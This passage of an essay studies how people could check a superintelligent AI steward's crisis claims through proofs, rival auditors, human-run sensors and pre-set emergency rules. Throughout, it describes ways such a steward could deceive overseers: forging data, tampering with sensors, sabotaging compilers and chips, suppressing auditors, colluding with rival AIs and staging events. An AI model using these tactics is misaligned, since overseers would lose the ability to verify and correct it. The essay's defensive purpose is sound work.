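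The same approach suits a claim that widely used encryption has a fatal flaw. Verifiers can create new keys, keep the secret halves to themselves and ask the steward to break them. They can check each answer in seconds, and the steward does not have to publish a method that criminals could copy. Success would show that the flaw exists, but not that anyone else was about to exploit it. The test would also miss a flaw that weakened the encryption without yet making it practical to break.

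Computer scientists have shown how far this kind of questioning can go. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, each using one number from every row and every column. A 40-by-40 table gives about 8 × 10⁴⁷ products, far too many for any computer to add one by one. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way for a weak verifier to check a claimed permanent:

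1. The verifier breaks the claim about the 40-by-40 table into claims about forty 39-by-39 tables.
2. The verifier uses random numbers to merge those forty claims into a single claim about one new 39-by-39 table.
3. The two sides repeat this with smaller and smaller tables until only one number is left, which the verifier checks directly.

If the original claim is false, the prover must keep making new false claims to support it, and can avoid detection only if the verifier draws an unlucky random number. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime of about 10¹⁸, the chance of this is less than one in a trillion. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

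The guarantee holds however intelligent the prover is, so it is the best evidence that a weak verifier can check a superintelligence. It requires a mathematical question, an input that both sides accept, random choices that the prover cannot predict, and a computer that runs the verifier's program correctly. A steward that had tampered with that computer could get a false claim accepted even though the mathematics is sound.

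Two rival AIs can make checking easier still. In a method that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in 2011, two computers run the same long calculation and report different results. The referee asks both for their state halfway through. If the states match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range in this way, and about 40 questions are enough to find the first step, out of a trillion, where the computers disagree. The referee can then do that step itself to see which computer is right. This works if at least one of them is honest. The steward and a rival could use the method to settle a dispute over the output of an epidemic simulation, but the referee would learn only which of them ran the simulation correctly, not whether it resembled the epidemic.

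### Computer-checked proofs and their starting points

Mathematicians can already accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI, if the proof is written in a language such as Lean, where a small program checks that every step follows the rules. In "AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems" (2024), Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of that year's six problems with proofs written in Lean, including one problem that only five human contestants solved.

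The checker can test a proof without information about how the AI found it or what it was for. If the checker is sound, it will accept only correct proofs, even from a dishonest AI. This is much better than relying on a track record, because the AI's earlier conduct no longer matters.

Someone still has to make sure that the AI has proved the right statement. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, the checker could have passed a proof of a different problem. A legislator who heard only that a steward's proof had passed the checker would not know which statement had been proved.

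A steward could write part of a crisis claim as a proof for Lean, a proof checker. For example, it might prove that if 4,000 people are infected today and each infects three others every five days, hospitals will run out of beds within three weeks. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't check how many people are infected, so the proof would pass even if the steward had invented half of the patients.

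Formal proof would still make the verifiers' work easier. The steward would have to state every assumption, so investigators would know which facts to check and could ignore the rest of the argument. In this example, they would need to count patients and measure how fast the infection spreads. Proof is less useful for the claim that no lesser measure would be enough, because that depends on how people would respond to quarantine, for which there are no axioms.

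### When opposed interests bring out the facts

Courts and legislatures often get information from people who want to influence their decisions. In "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed when this works.

Suppose a legislature can extend a steward's mandate by up to 24 months, and would choose two months if it knew all the facts. The steward wants a longer extension and a rival AI wants a shorter one. If the legislature leans towards twelve months, the rival gains by revealing the facts showing that twelve is too long. If it leans towards no extension, the steward gains by revealing the evidence of danger. One of the two has a reason to correct the legislature whichever way it errs. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a naive decision-maker who does not know what to ask can reach the fully informed decision in such a contest.

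Their result requires that the parties between them know the relevant facts and that the decision-maker can verify any fact presented, so the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the steward can forge laboratory results, the legislature may receive two contradictory reports and have no way to choose between them. Competition therefore helps people find facts they could verify, but it does not make other facts verifiable.

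National rivalry might give the AI systems opposed interests. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that if the United States and China cannot agree on one system, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman would oversee the rest of the world. Neyman leaves open how they would settle disputes, such as when the American watchman tries to prevent an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tries to block the intervention.

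Each watchman's government would want it to expose the other's false alarms. The division of territory would make this harder, because each would know least about the places the other watched. Two systems meant to check each other's crisis claims would therefore need to watch the same places.

### Rivals that all gain from AI rule

The American and Chinese watchmen might disagree about Taiwan and still both prefer a world in which AI watchmen stay in power. In the legislature example, the rival AI would then also want a long extension, and neither side would reveal the facts that favour a short one.

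Critics of Drexler's argument think superintelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. Each system might predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to do the same. People could not join such a pact because they could not predict the systems well enough. In a 2022 online discussion, Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach on these grounds calls for "something like a theorem", and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AIs fail to align with each other. Others add that AIs with unrelated aims have no more reason to side with each other than with humans.

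The outcome may depend on what each auditor expects the others to do. If every auditor knows a crisis is false, and a single exposure would end AI rule, then an auditor that values the reward for exposing the fraud at 1 and the continuation of AI rule at 50 will expose it only if it thinks there is at least a 98% chance that somebody else will do so anyway. At any lower chance, its expected loss from ending AI rule is greater than the reward.

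With three auditors, each would speak up only if it thought the other two were each at least 86% likely to do so. With twenty auditors, the threshold falls to about 19%. A large group can still stay silent if each member is confident that the others will, but modest doubt is enough to make them rush to claim the reward. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is based on each auditor deciding independently. It may help explain why some people who find Drexler convincing about large groups still expect two superintelligent debaters to collude.

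Designers could also raise the reward, but an AI that cares about the distant future might value continued AI rule far more than anything people could offer. A predictor like Bengio's would avoid this problem if it had no preferences.

### Auditors that depend on the steward's data

Honest rivals may still miss a false claim if the steward supplies their evidence. They can search that evidence for contradictions, and a capable rival would probably find some that people would miss. An invented epidemic, for example, has to be consistent with pharmacy sales, school absences, sewage samples and flight records. But the steward can run the same tests before it releases the data and remove any contradictions it finds.

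Debate has this weakness at its last step. In the Porto example, the judge settles the matter by telephoning households. A steward that ran the telephone network could answer those calls itself. The rival might know the voices were fake but be unable to prove it to the judge.

Years before a crisis, a rival may learn a false picture of how common plots and outbreaks are if its developers train it on records kept by the steward. Having different companies build the rivals would help only partly, since the companies might buy the same records, and current models from different developers already share many errors.

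Supporters can reply that rivals need only some evidence from outside the steward's control, such as readings from human-run sensors. Even a small amount may be very useful. If the steward must submit all its data before a rival randomly chooses which towns human inspectors will visit, it cannot know in advance which false reports will be checked. Suppose it has invented outbreaks in 20 of 100 towns. Inspectors who visit ten of the 100 towns have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one false outbreak. The steward could lower its chance of being caught by inventing fewer outbreaks, but then it would have a smaller crisis to report.

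### A steward that must suppress its own auditors

Neyman's watchman must prevent rival superintelligences, or audit them to make sure they will not do anything it would want to prevent. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely allow other AIs to become more capable. These duties are central to the proposal because a hostile superintelligence would be the greatest threat to the peace. They also mean that any AI that audited the steward would need the steward's permission to exist and would be less capable by design.

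An auditor that had to satisfy the steward would lack independence of position. It might also lose independence of judgement, since the steward could oversee its training and reject designs that seemed too likely to disagree with the steward. The steward could do this in good faith, because it might see a system that could overturn its crisis claims as a danger to the peace.

One reply is that auditors do not need to be as capable as the steward. In an interactive proof, the verifier can be far weaker than the prover. Debate is more demanding, because the rival must be able to find the flaw in the steward's argument, which would become harder as the gap in ability grew. An auditor that the founders built and then froze would avoid the steward's influence, but it would fall further behind each time the steward was upgraded.

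The founders could instead exempt some auditors from the steward's control. Predictors that cannot act would be the easiest to exempt because they are less dangerous than systems with their own goals, although people could still use a powerful predictor to plan an attack. Neyman also mentions dividing the watchman into several systems, with one choosing actions, another checking that they fall within the watchman's duties and a third carrying them out. The checking system could then be as capable as the others without counting as an outside rival. It would need its own evidence and a separate origin to be of much use against a false crisis.

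Any exemption creates another kind of crisis claim, in which the steward says that an auditor has become dangerous and must be shut down at once. The accusation might be true, and the accused auditor would be the system best able to refute it. The founders could forbid the steward to act until a different auditor or a court had examined the evidence, but if the accusation were true, a dangerous AI would keep running during the review.

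## The view that people should run their own sensors

Supporters of human-run sensors would first give verifiers some evidence that does not come from the steward. People would own and operate seismographs, telescopes, air samplers and gene sequencers, and would interpret the readings without any AI's help. The main precedent is arms control, in which governments have spent decades collecting facts about opponents who had good reasons to cheat.

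Nuclear verification usually starts with a declaration. Under the nonproliferation treaties described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then check that none of it is used for weapons. Governments also watch each other with their own satellites, and several treaties forbid the parties to interfere with this monitoring or hide things from it, according to a study from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. A steward's mandate could include the same ban, so that jamming a sensor would be a breach even if nobody could prove what the sensor would have recorded.

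### Sensors on the other side's territory

A sensor for small underground explosions works best close to the test site, so it may have to stand on the suspected country's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on how anyone could trust its data. He called the country where the sensor stands the "host" and the country that wants the readings the "monitor".

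If the sensor encrypts its readings, the host can't read what is leaving its territory and may suspect that the sensor is also spying. The sensor could instead send each reading unencrypted, with a short tag computed from the reading and a secret key. If the host changed the reading, the tag would no longer match. But the monitor has the key too, so it could invent a reading, tag it correctly and accuse the host of a test that never happened. A third country could not tell which of them was lying.

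In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposes combining several private channels. Each party puts its own key into the sensor, and the sensor sends every reading with a tag for each key. All the parties would then have to conspire to produce a convincing forgery. Everybody can read the data, and each party has to trust only the part it supplied.

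A steward would be in the host's position because it would manage the networks and power lines that the sensors depend on. A legislature, a foreign government and a university could each hold a key. The steward should also hold one, because officials who wanted to remove an honest steward might forge normal readings during a real emergency.

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked properly and that any cheat would tamper with the data afterwards. That is a much bigger assumption when the possible cheat is a superintelligence.

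### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is nearly complete. The treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* provides for four types of station, and the remaining facilities are laboratories.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
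|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at some stations, radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

Seismic stations can locate an underground event within minutes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, while an earthquake usually produces more shear. Vibrations cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive gas can, if some leaks out and the wind carries it to a station. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, seismographs registered the explosion at once, and a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon about two weeks later.

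Every member state has equal access to all the data, both raw and processed. The data centre publishes lists of events but lets governments decide what each event was, so a country that distrusts the centre's analysis can do its own. The organisation may inspect the equipment and communication links at any station.

A dispute in February 2026 showed the limits of the network. A US official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the charge an invented pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The CTBTO said on the day of the accusation that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, another US official gave the exact time and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then reported two very small tremors, twelve seconds apart, at that time.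 Both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the size above which the network can reliably identify a test, so their cause remained unknown.

Outside analysts did not settle the question either. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, searched earthquake databases and found no event at the Chinese test site. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal with the strong compressional waves that an explosion would produce. But a natural earthquake recorded by only one good station can look the same, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The US official had also alleged that China muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites an estimate that this reduces the apparent size of an explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40, which would make a 300-tonne test look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

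A steward would know the sensitivity of every public instrument and could claim a danger just too small for any of them to detect. People would then be in NORSAR's position, unable to confirm the claim or rule it out. The dispute also suggests a modest remedy. People could insist on exact times and places, since the tremors came to public attention only after the accuser gave the exact minute of the alleged event.

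### Attacks that must show up twice

The United States applies a stricter rule to warnings of a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars bounce radio waves off missiles in flight. Officers want to see an attack in both before they treat it as confirmed, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. The two methods rely on different physics, so an accident that causes a false alarm in one should not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket flame in satellite data, but it does not return a radar echo.

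Suppose each system gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. Either alone would give one about every fourteen months. If their errors are unrelated, both would give a false alarm in the same hour about once in 11,000 years.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US warning centre in Colorado and at several other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off. The screens all agreed because they depended on the same faulty data, so checking more of them would have made the officers more confident without giving them any new evidence about whether the attack was real.

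A sensor error caused the Soviet missile alarm of 26 September 1983. A satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not yet check the warning against ground radars, which could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon minutes later. He still reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new satellites. The radars never detected any missiles, and investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

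Radar settled the matter in 1983 only after Petrov had made his decision. A legislature that hears of a crisis in the last days of a mandate may also have to vote before data from a second sensor arrives. Both alarms were accidents, and when sunlight caused the false satellite warning, nobody was trying to deceive the radars as well. A steward inventing an attack would know about the two-sensor rule and try to satisfy it.

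### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The method worked about as well as anyone could hope on an asteroid that astronomers discovered in the last week of 2024. They had agreed years earlier on what would count as an alarm. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan how to deflect asteroids, set out three thresholds in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

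- The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning if an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
- Governments begin planning on the ground if the chance exceeds 10%, the object is wider than 20 metres and the impact would come within 20 years.
- Space agencies begin planning a mission if the chance exceeds 1%, the object is wider than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years.

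The group chose 1% as a compromise between frightening people needlessly and warning them too late.

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the NEODyS group in Italy, calculated its orbit and soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, and an impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

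| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimates of all three centres passed 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issued its first formal warning for any asteroid |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate reached its peak |
| 19 February | About half the peak | New observations came in from the Very Large Telescope in Chile |
| 21 February | Below 1% | The estimate fell below the warning threshold |
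| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear the next day |

The percentages come mostly from IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) and *Final Notification* (2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) puts the peak slightly lower, at 2.8%, and explains that impact estimates for asteroids often rise before falling sharply.

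A simplified calculation shows why the estimated chance of impact can rise before it falls. In January, astronomers could say only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a thin strip of space in December 2032. If the strip is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it, the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better measurements might shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

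So a steward whose mandate ended on 18 February 2025 could have truthfully told legislators that the estimated chance of impact had more than doubled in three weeks. Five days later it was close to zero. Legislators could have protected themselves by asking how the estimate was likely to change. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, by the NASA orbit specialist Farnocchia (2025), presented simulations of this two weeks before the peak. The chance would probably fall below 0.1% by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%. Waiting two months would have done little harm, since any impact was almost eight years away.

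*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations from 63 stations. IAWN had 61 signatories in 28 countries, and its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists participants from the United States, Russia, China and several small private observatories. No government could have corrupted all of these participants without the others noticing. But the stations sent their measurements to a single clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and the three calculating centres all worked from its data.

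The centres did not keep their calculations separate either. Farnocchia describes meetings on 22 and 23 January at which they compared results, traced the reasons for their differences and agreed that they should all cross 1% at the same time. This was sensible if the aim was to catch errors and avoid confusing the public, but it means that their simultaneous crossing four days later is little evidence that three separate teams would have reached the same answer. Outside the centres, the Asteroid Institute, a private group, ran its own impact analysis (Kennedy, 2025, *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*). In tests on five other asteroids, a separately built program described in *NEOForCE* (2025) mostly agreed with NASA's but found several unlikely impacts that NASA's had missed.

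The asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view, and the question stayed open for another year. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes how astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find it again in February 2026. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), it will miss the Moon by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800.

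That answer rests on one telescope, but old photographs support it. Two observatories photographed the right part of the sky in August 2016, eight years before anyone knew the asteroid existed. *2024 YR4* (2026) argues that their images should have shown it unless it was in one of the gaps in their coverage. An asteroid in those gaps would pass the Moon at 20,000 to 28,000 kilometres or at 51,000 to 57,000, and the Webb result falls in the nearer range.

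### A hidden AI, a virus and a forecast

An asteroid claim is easier to check independently because nobody controls access to the sky and an asteroid can't change course in response to being watched. The crises a steward is more likely to claim lack one or both of these advantages.

Suppose the steward reports that somebody is secretly training a hostile superintelligence. Training a powerful AI takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave traces. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposed treaty under which the United States and China would track all such chips. The forecasters who proposed it estimate that sales records and searches for large data centres could locate 98.5% of them. If the steward names a building, people can measure its power consumption, photograph its waste heat with an infrared camera and go inside. Finding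 out what the chips are computing takes monitoring equipment that the forecasters think is one or two years from being ready.

If the steward replies that the hidden AI is running on the other 1.5% of chips, inspectors won't know where to look. In a world with 20 million AI chips, that would be 300,000. An upper limit on what so few chips could do would still be useful. The forecasters calculate that a government secretly using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, the steward's claim is a poor reason for an emergency extension this month. The time needed to gain such an advantage will shrink as chips and training methods improve. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once a university-sized computer is enough to train a dangerous AI, no inspection scheme of this kind can work.

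Doctors can apply the two-sensor rule to an engineered virus once people are ill. A gene sequencer depends on software and a reference database, while an antibody test depends on a chemical reaction in a patient's blood, so a single software fault would not produce the same false result in both. Sensors cannot detect a virus stored in a freezer. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, notes that remote sensing was known to be inadequate for biological weapons during the Cold War, and that East and West could not agree on inspections. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons included no means of verifying compliance. Hunger and Zmorzynska (2011), in *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC*, say this made some countries reluctant to join. People who wanted to check a steward's claims about secret laboratories would have to build most of the system from scratch.

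No instrument can measure what would happen if the steward left office. The asteroid warning was also a forecast, made almost eight years ahead, but people could check it because anyone with the observations could calculate the orbit from accepted laws of physics. No such laws let anyone calculate from today's troop movements whether there will be a war next year. Sensors could test the steward's premises, such as the claim that an army has moved fuel and ammunition to a border, but people would have to judge for themselves whether those premises made war likely.

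### How a steward could reach the instruments

The discussion so far has assumed that the sensors are sound, but a steward could corrupt them before anybody switched them on, by influencing the companies that make them. The CIA and West German intelligence did something similar with cipher machines. From 1970, they secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold the machines to governments around the world, and they rigged many of them to make the messages readable. Tampering can also be too fine for inspectors to see. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors could make a chip's random numbers predictable. The altered chip would look normal under a microscope and pass its built-in tests. A sensor with such a chip would generate keys that the attacker could guess.

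Inspectors who read all of a sensor's software might also miss a trap. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson's attack works like this:

1. The attacker alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the computer's login program, it adds a secret password.
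2. The attacker also makes the compiler add both alterations whenever it translates a new version of the compiler.
3. The attacker translates this altered compiler once and then deletes every trace of the alterations from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the computer still accepts the secret password, and so will computers that use later versions of the compiler. The same trick could make a seismograph report an earthquake on command, even if its published source code contained nothing suspicious.

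Readings can also be falsified or delayed on their way to the people who need them. The Stuxnet program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. One version recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators while it did the damage. A steward in control of the network could do the same, or delay the readings that contradicted its claims until after the vote.

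A steward could also bribe or blackmail a technician, but it might only need to send a plausible notice that a batch of sensors reads too low. Conscientious technicians would then miscalibrate the sensors themselves.

The steward could even leave the instruments alone and stage the event itself, for example by releasing a virus. Seismographs would correctly record a large conventional explosion that it set off in a mine. The steward would know that the event was staged, but getting an AI to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

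### What the HAWK attack means for signed readings

Digital signatures are the usual defence for data in transit. The sensor signs each reading with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed it. To forge a signature without the private key, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard, though a superintelligence might be able to solve it.

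In July 2026 an AI showed that experts can be wrong about how secure a signature scheme is. HAWK, a new scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review, and in May the US standards agency NIST (2026) had listed it among nine candidates for a possible new standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. The model discovered a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. The attack cut the work needed to break a small version of the scheme from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

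Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security firm, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about seventeen hours. NIST now lists it as withdrawn.

No sensor in use became less secure that day, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The full-sized version also remained impractical to break. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its strength but removed most of its advantage over rival schemes. The attack does not work on other signature schemes, including those that use the same broad family of mathematics.

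The HAWK attack weakens the argument that a scheme is safe because experts have studied it for years and found nothing. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack used only well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. The post adds that too few people have ever studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. People learned of the attack because Anthropic chose to publish it. A steward that found a similar flaw in a scheme that sensors relied on could keep it secret and forge readings for years.

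Sensors can rely on safer mathematics. Some existing US standards build signatures from hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Cryptography Engineering considers ordinary ciphers robust because their designers deliberately made them messy, leaving little structure for an attacker to exploit. Designers build hash functions in much the same way. Mythos made much less progress against hash functions, with Anthropic reporting gains of less than tenfold against two of them.

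When only a few parties need to check a sensor's readings, they can detect forgeries with a method that no amount of intelligence can break. The sensor and a verifier share a list of secret random numbers, which someone carries to the sensor by hand. To send a reading *m*, the sensor takes the next two unused numbers from the list, *a* and *b*, and attaches the tag *a* × *m* + *b*, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. An attacker who sees the reading and its tag can narrow the secret numbers down only to *p* equally likely pairs, and each pair gives a different tag for any false reading the attacker might substitute. The attacker's chance of guessing the right tag is therefore 1 in *p*, or about one in a trillion if *p* is about a trillion.

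The verifier could still forge readings, because it has the same list. Simmons's remedy works here too, with a separate list for each verifier. But the method depends on the numbers being secret and random, and it does not protect against a sensor that somebody rigged at the factory.

### Old instruments, mixed suppliers and many owners

Using simple sensors gives people some protection against rigged ones. A seismograph that moves a pen across a paper drum has no software, and a mechanic can take it apart and understand every piece. Photographic film detects radiation without electronics. In 1945 Kodak found that some of its film had fogged in the box. The physicist Julian Webb traced the fault to radioactive dust in the packaging, and the dust to the first atomic bomb test, which the US government had carried out in secret. Simple instruments are less sensitive than modern ones, and people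 have to read them by hand. They can detect earthquakes, explosions and fallout, but not a hidden AI.

Where people need computers, they can buy from several suppliers and compare the results. The programmer David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 how this could expose Thompson's trap. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the final product with the suspect compiler bit by bit. With suitable controls, any difference means something is wrong. The test fails if both compilers contain the same trap. Computers from different brands may also contain chips from the same factory, since only a few factories in the world make advanced chips. Equipment built before the steward existed would be safer, for as long as people could keep it running.

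Sealed archives are also useful because their records predate the claim being checked. In 2004 the asteroid Apophis briefly had almost a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, and Micheli and colleagues recount that images taken three months before its discovery ended the alarm within days. Laboratories could store blood and sewage samples in the same way, and retest them if a steward later claimed that a virus had been spreading for months. For digital records, an archive can publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the day's data, in a printed newspaper. To hide a later change to the data, someone would also have to alter every surviving copy of the paper. A steward could still falsify the readings before the archive sealed them, but it would have to plan its crisis that far ahead.

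Spreading the sensors among many small owners makes them harder to corrupt through bribery or break-ins. Suppose thousands of households own air samplers, and officials pick 20 at random after the steward announces a crisis. If the steward has corrupted one sampler in ten, the chance that most of the 20 are corrupt is less than one in a million. If it has corrupted four in ten, the chance is about 13%. These figures hold only if the steward has to corrupt the samplers one at a time. If the samplers all get software updates from the same manufacturer, one bad update could corrupt all of them at once.

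People with small instruments also cannot see everything. Amateurs and modest observatories could follow the asteroid 2024 YR4 while it was bright, but it was too faint for most of them by the time of the warning in late January. In the second half of February, nearly all the new measurements that ruled out an impact came from a few of the world's largest telescopes.

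## The view that crisis criteria and roles should be fixed in advance

Sensors can count patients or track an asteroid, but somebody still has to decide whether the readings amount to an emergency. The asteroid network wrote down its 1% threshold years before it needed one. Supporters of written criteria likewise want people to decide, before a steward takes office, what counts as a crisis, who declares it and what follows.

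One reason to fix the criteria in advance is to limit cherry-picking, which a steward can do without forging any data. Suppose a steward watches 100 unrelated indicators, such as hospital admissions and fuel shipments, and each has a 1% chance of reaching an alarming level by accident in the last month of a mandate. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and the steward could build a crisis claim around a truthful report of it. If the mandate names five indicators in advance, the chance falls to about 5%.

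Written plans also save time. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) proposes emergency powers that activate automatically under pre-defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) recommends plans with triggers, regular drills and clear duties for each agency. Both papers deal with crises that AI causes and humans manage. Automatic activation is riskier if the powers go to a steward, because it may be able to bring about the triggering condition itself. Under a safer law, meeting the condition would allow a vote on new powers but would never grant them automatically.

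### Who may declare the emergency

The Roman Republic kept the person who declared an emergency apart from the person who ruled during it. According to the law professor Ackerman (2004), the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator, but the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. The consuls therefore lost power when they declared an emergency, and they had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew his term or start an offensive war, and depended on the Senate for money. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit.

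Those rules lasted only while someone could enforce them. The office fell out of use, and when the general Sulla revived it in 82 BC, he held it without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men had armies that the Senate could not match.

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, contrast the Roman model with constitutions that let one official both declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. Under Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution, for example, the president must consult others but decides alone. Charles de Gaulle invoked the article in April 1961, when four generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

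A steward's mandate could follow Rome by forbidding the steward to declare an emergency and giving that job to people who would lose by declaring one. A legislature that would take back the steward's powers is in much the same position as the consuls, but a ministry that would close when the steward left has a reason to keep the steward in place.

The consuls had another advantage, because they could learn of an approaching army without asking the man who would become dictator. A legislature that hears about a virus only from the steward has the right to declare an emergency but no independent grounds for doing so. Rost argues that using an override must not require abilities that the humans who hold it lack. Written criteria can help, because a legislator who cannot judge an epidemic model can still see whether hospitals in three countries have each reported 50 deaths.

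### Making each extension harder to win

A time limit on emergency powers does little if renewal is easy. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been under a state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasted at most a year, but a simple majority of parliament could renew it indefinitely. He proposes that each extension should need more votes than the one before.

| Stage of the emergency | Approval needed | Votes that can block it in a legislature of 100 |
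|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later extension | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman's reasoning is partly about elections. A governing party can campaign on an emergency by asking voters to unite behind it, but it cannot easily pose as the country's saviour if it needs the opposition's votes to continue the emergency. A steward would not stand for election, though politicians who owed their positions to it might.

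The scheme would end some declared emergencies while the danger was still real. The World Health Organization's emergency over COVID-19 lasted more than three years, and under Ackerman's rule 21 of every 100 members could have ended it from about the eighth month. They could also have traded their votes for unrelated favours. Ackerman designed the rule for occasional terrorist attacks, and concedes that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent.

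Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his prescription. The objection has some force for a steward too. Legislators who are too frightened to refuse new powers may also be too frightened to keep a rule that limits those powers, and a simple majority can repeal the rule if it is an ordinary statute. The founders of a stewardship could avoid part of this problem by writing the rule into the mandate before the steward existed and requiring an 80% majority to change it.

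Leaving the decision to a vote need not slow it down. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) argues that political controls can sometimes take effect faster than legal ones.

### Making a true warning believable

*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) starts from the opposite worry, that people will disbelieve a leader who is telling the truth. A dishonest leader can say everything an honest one would, so speeches are poor evidence of honesty. It proposes that leaders take actions that would harm a badly motivated leader more than a well-motivated one.

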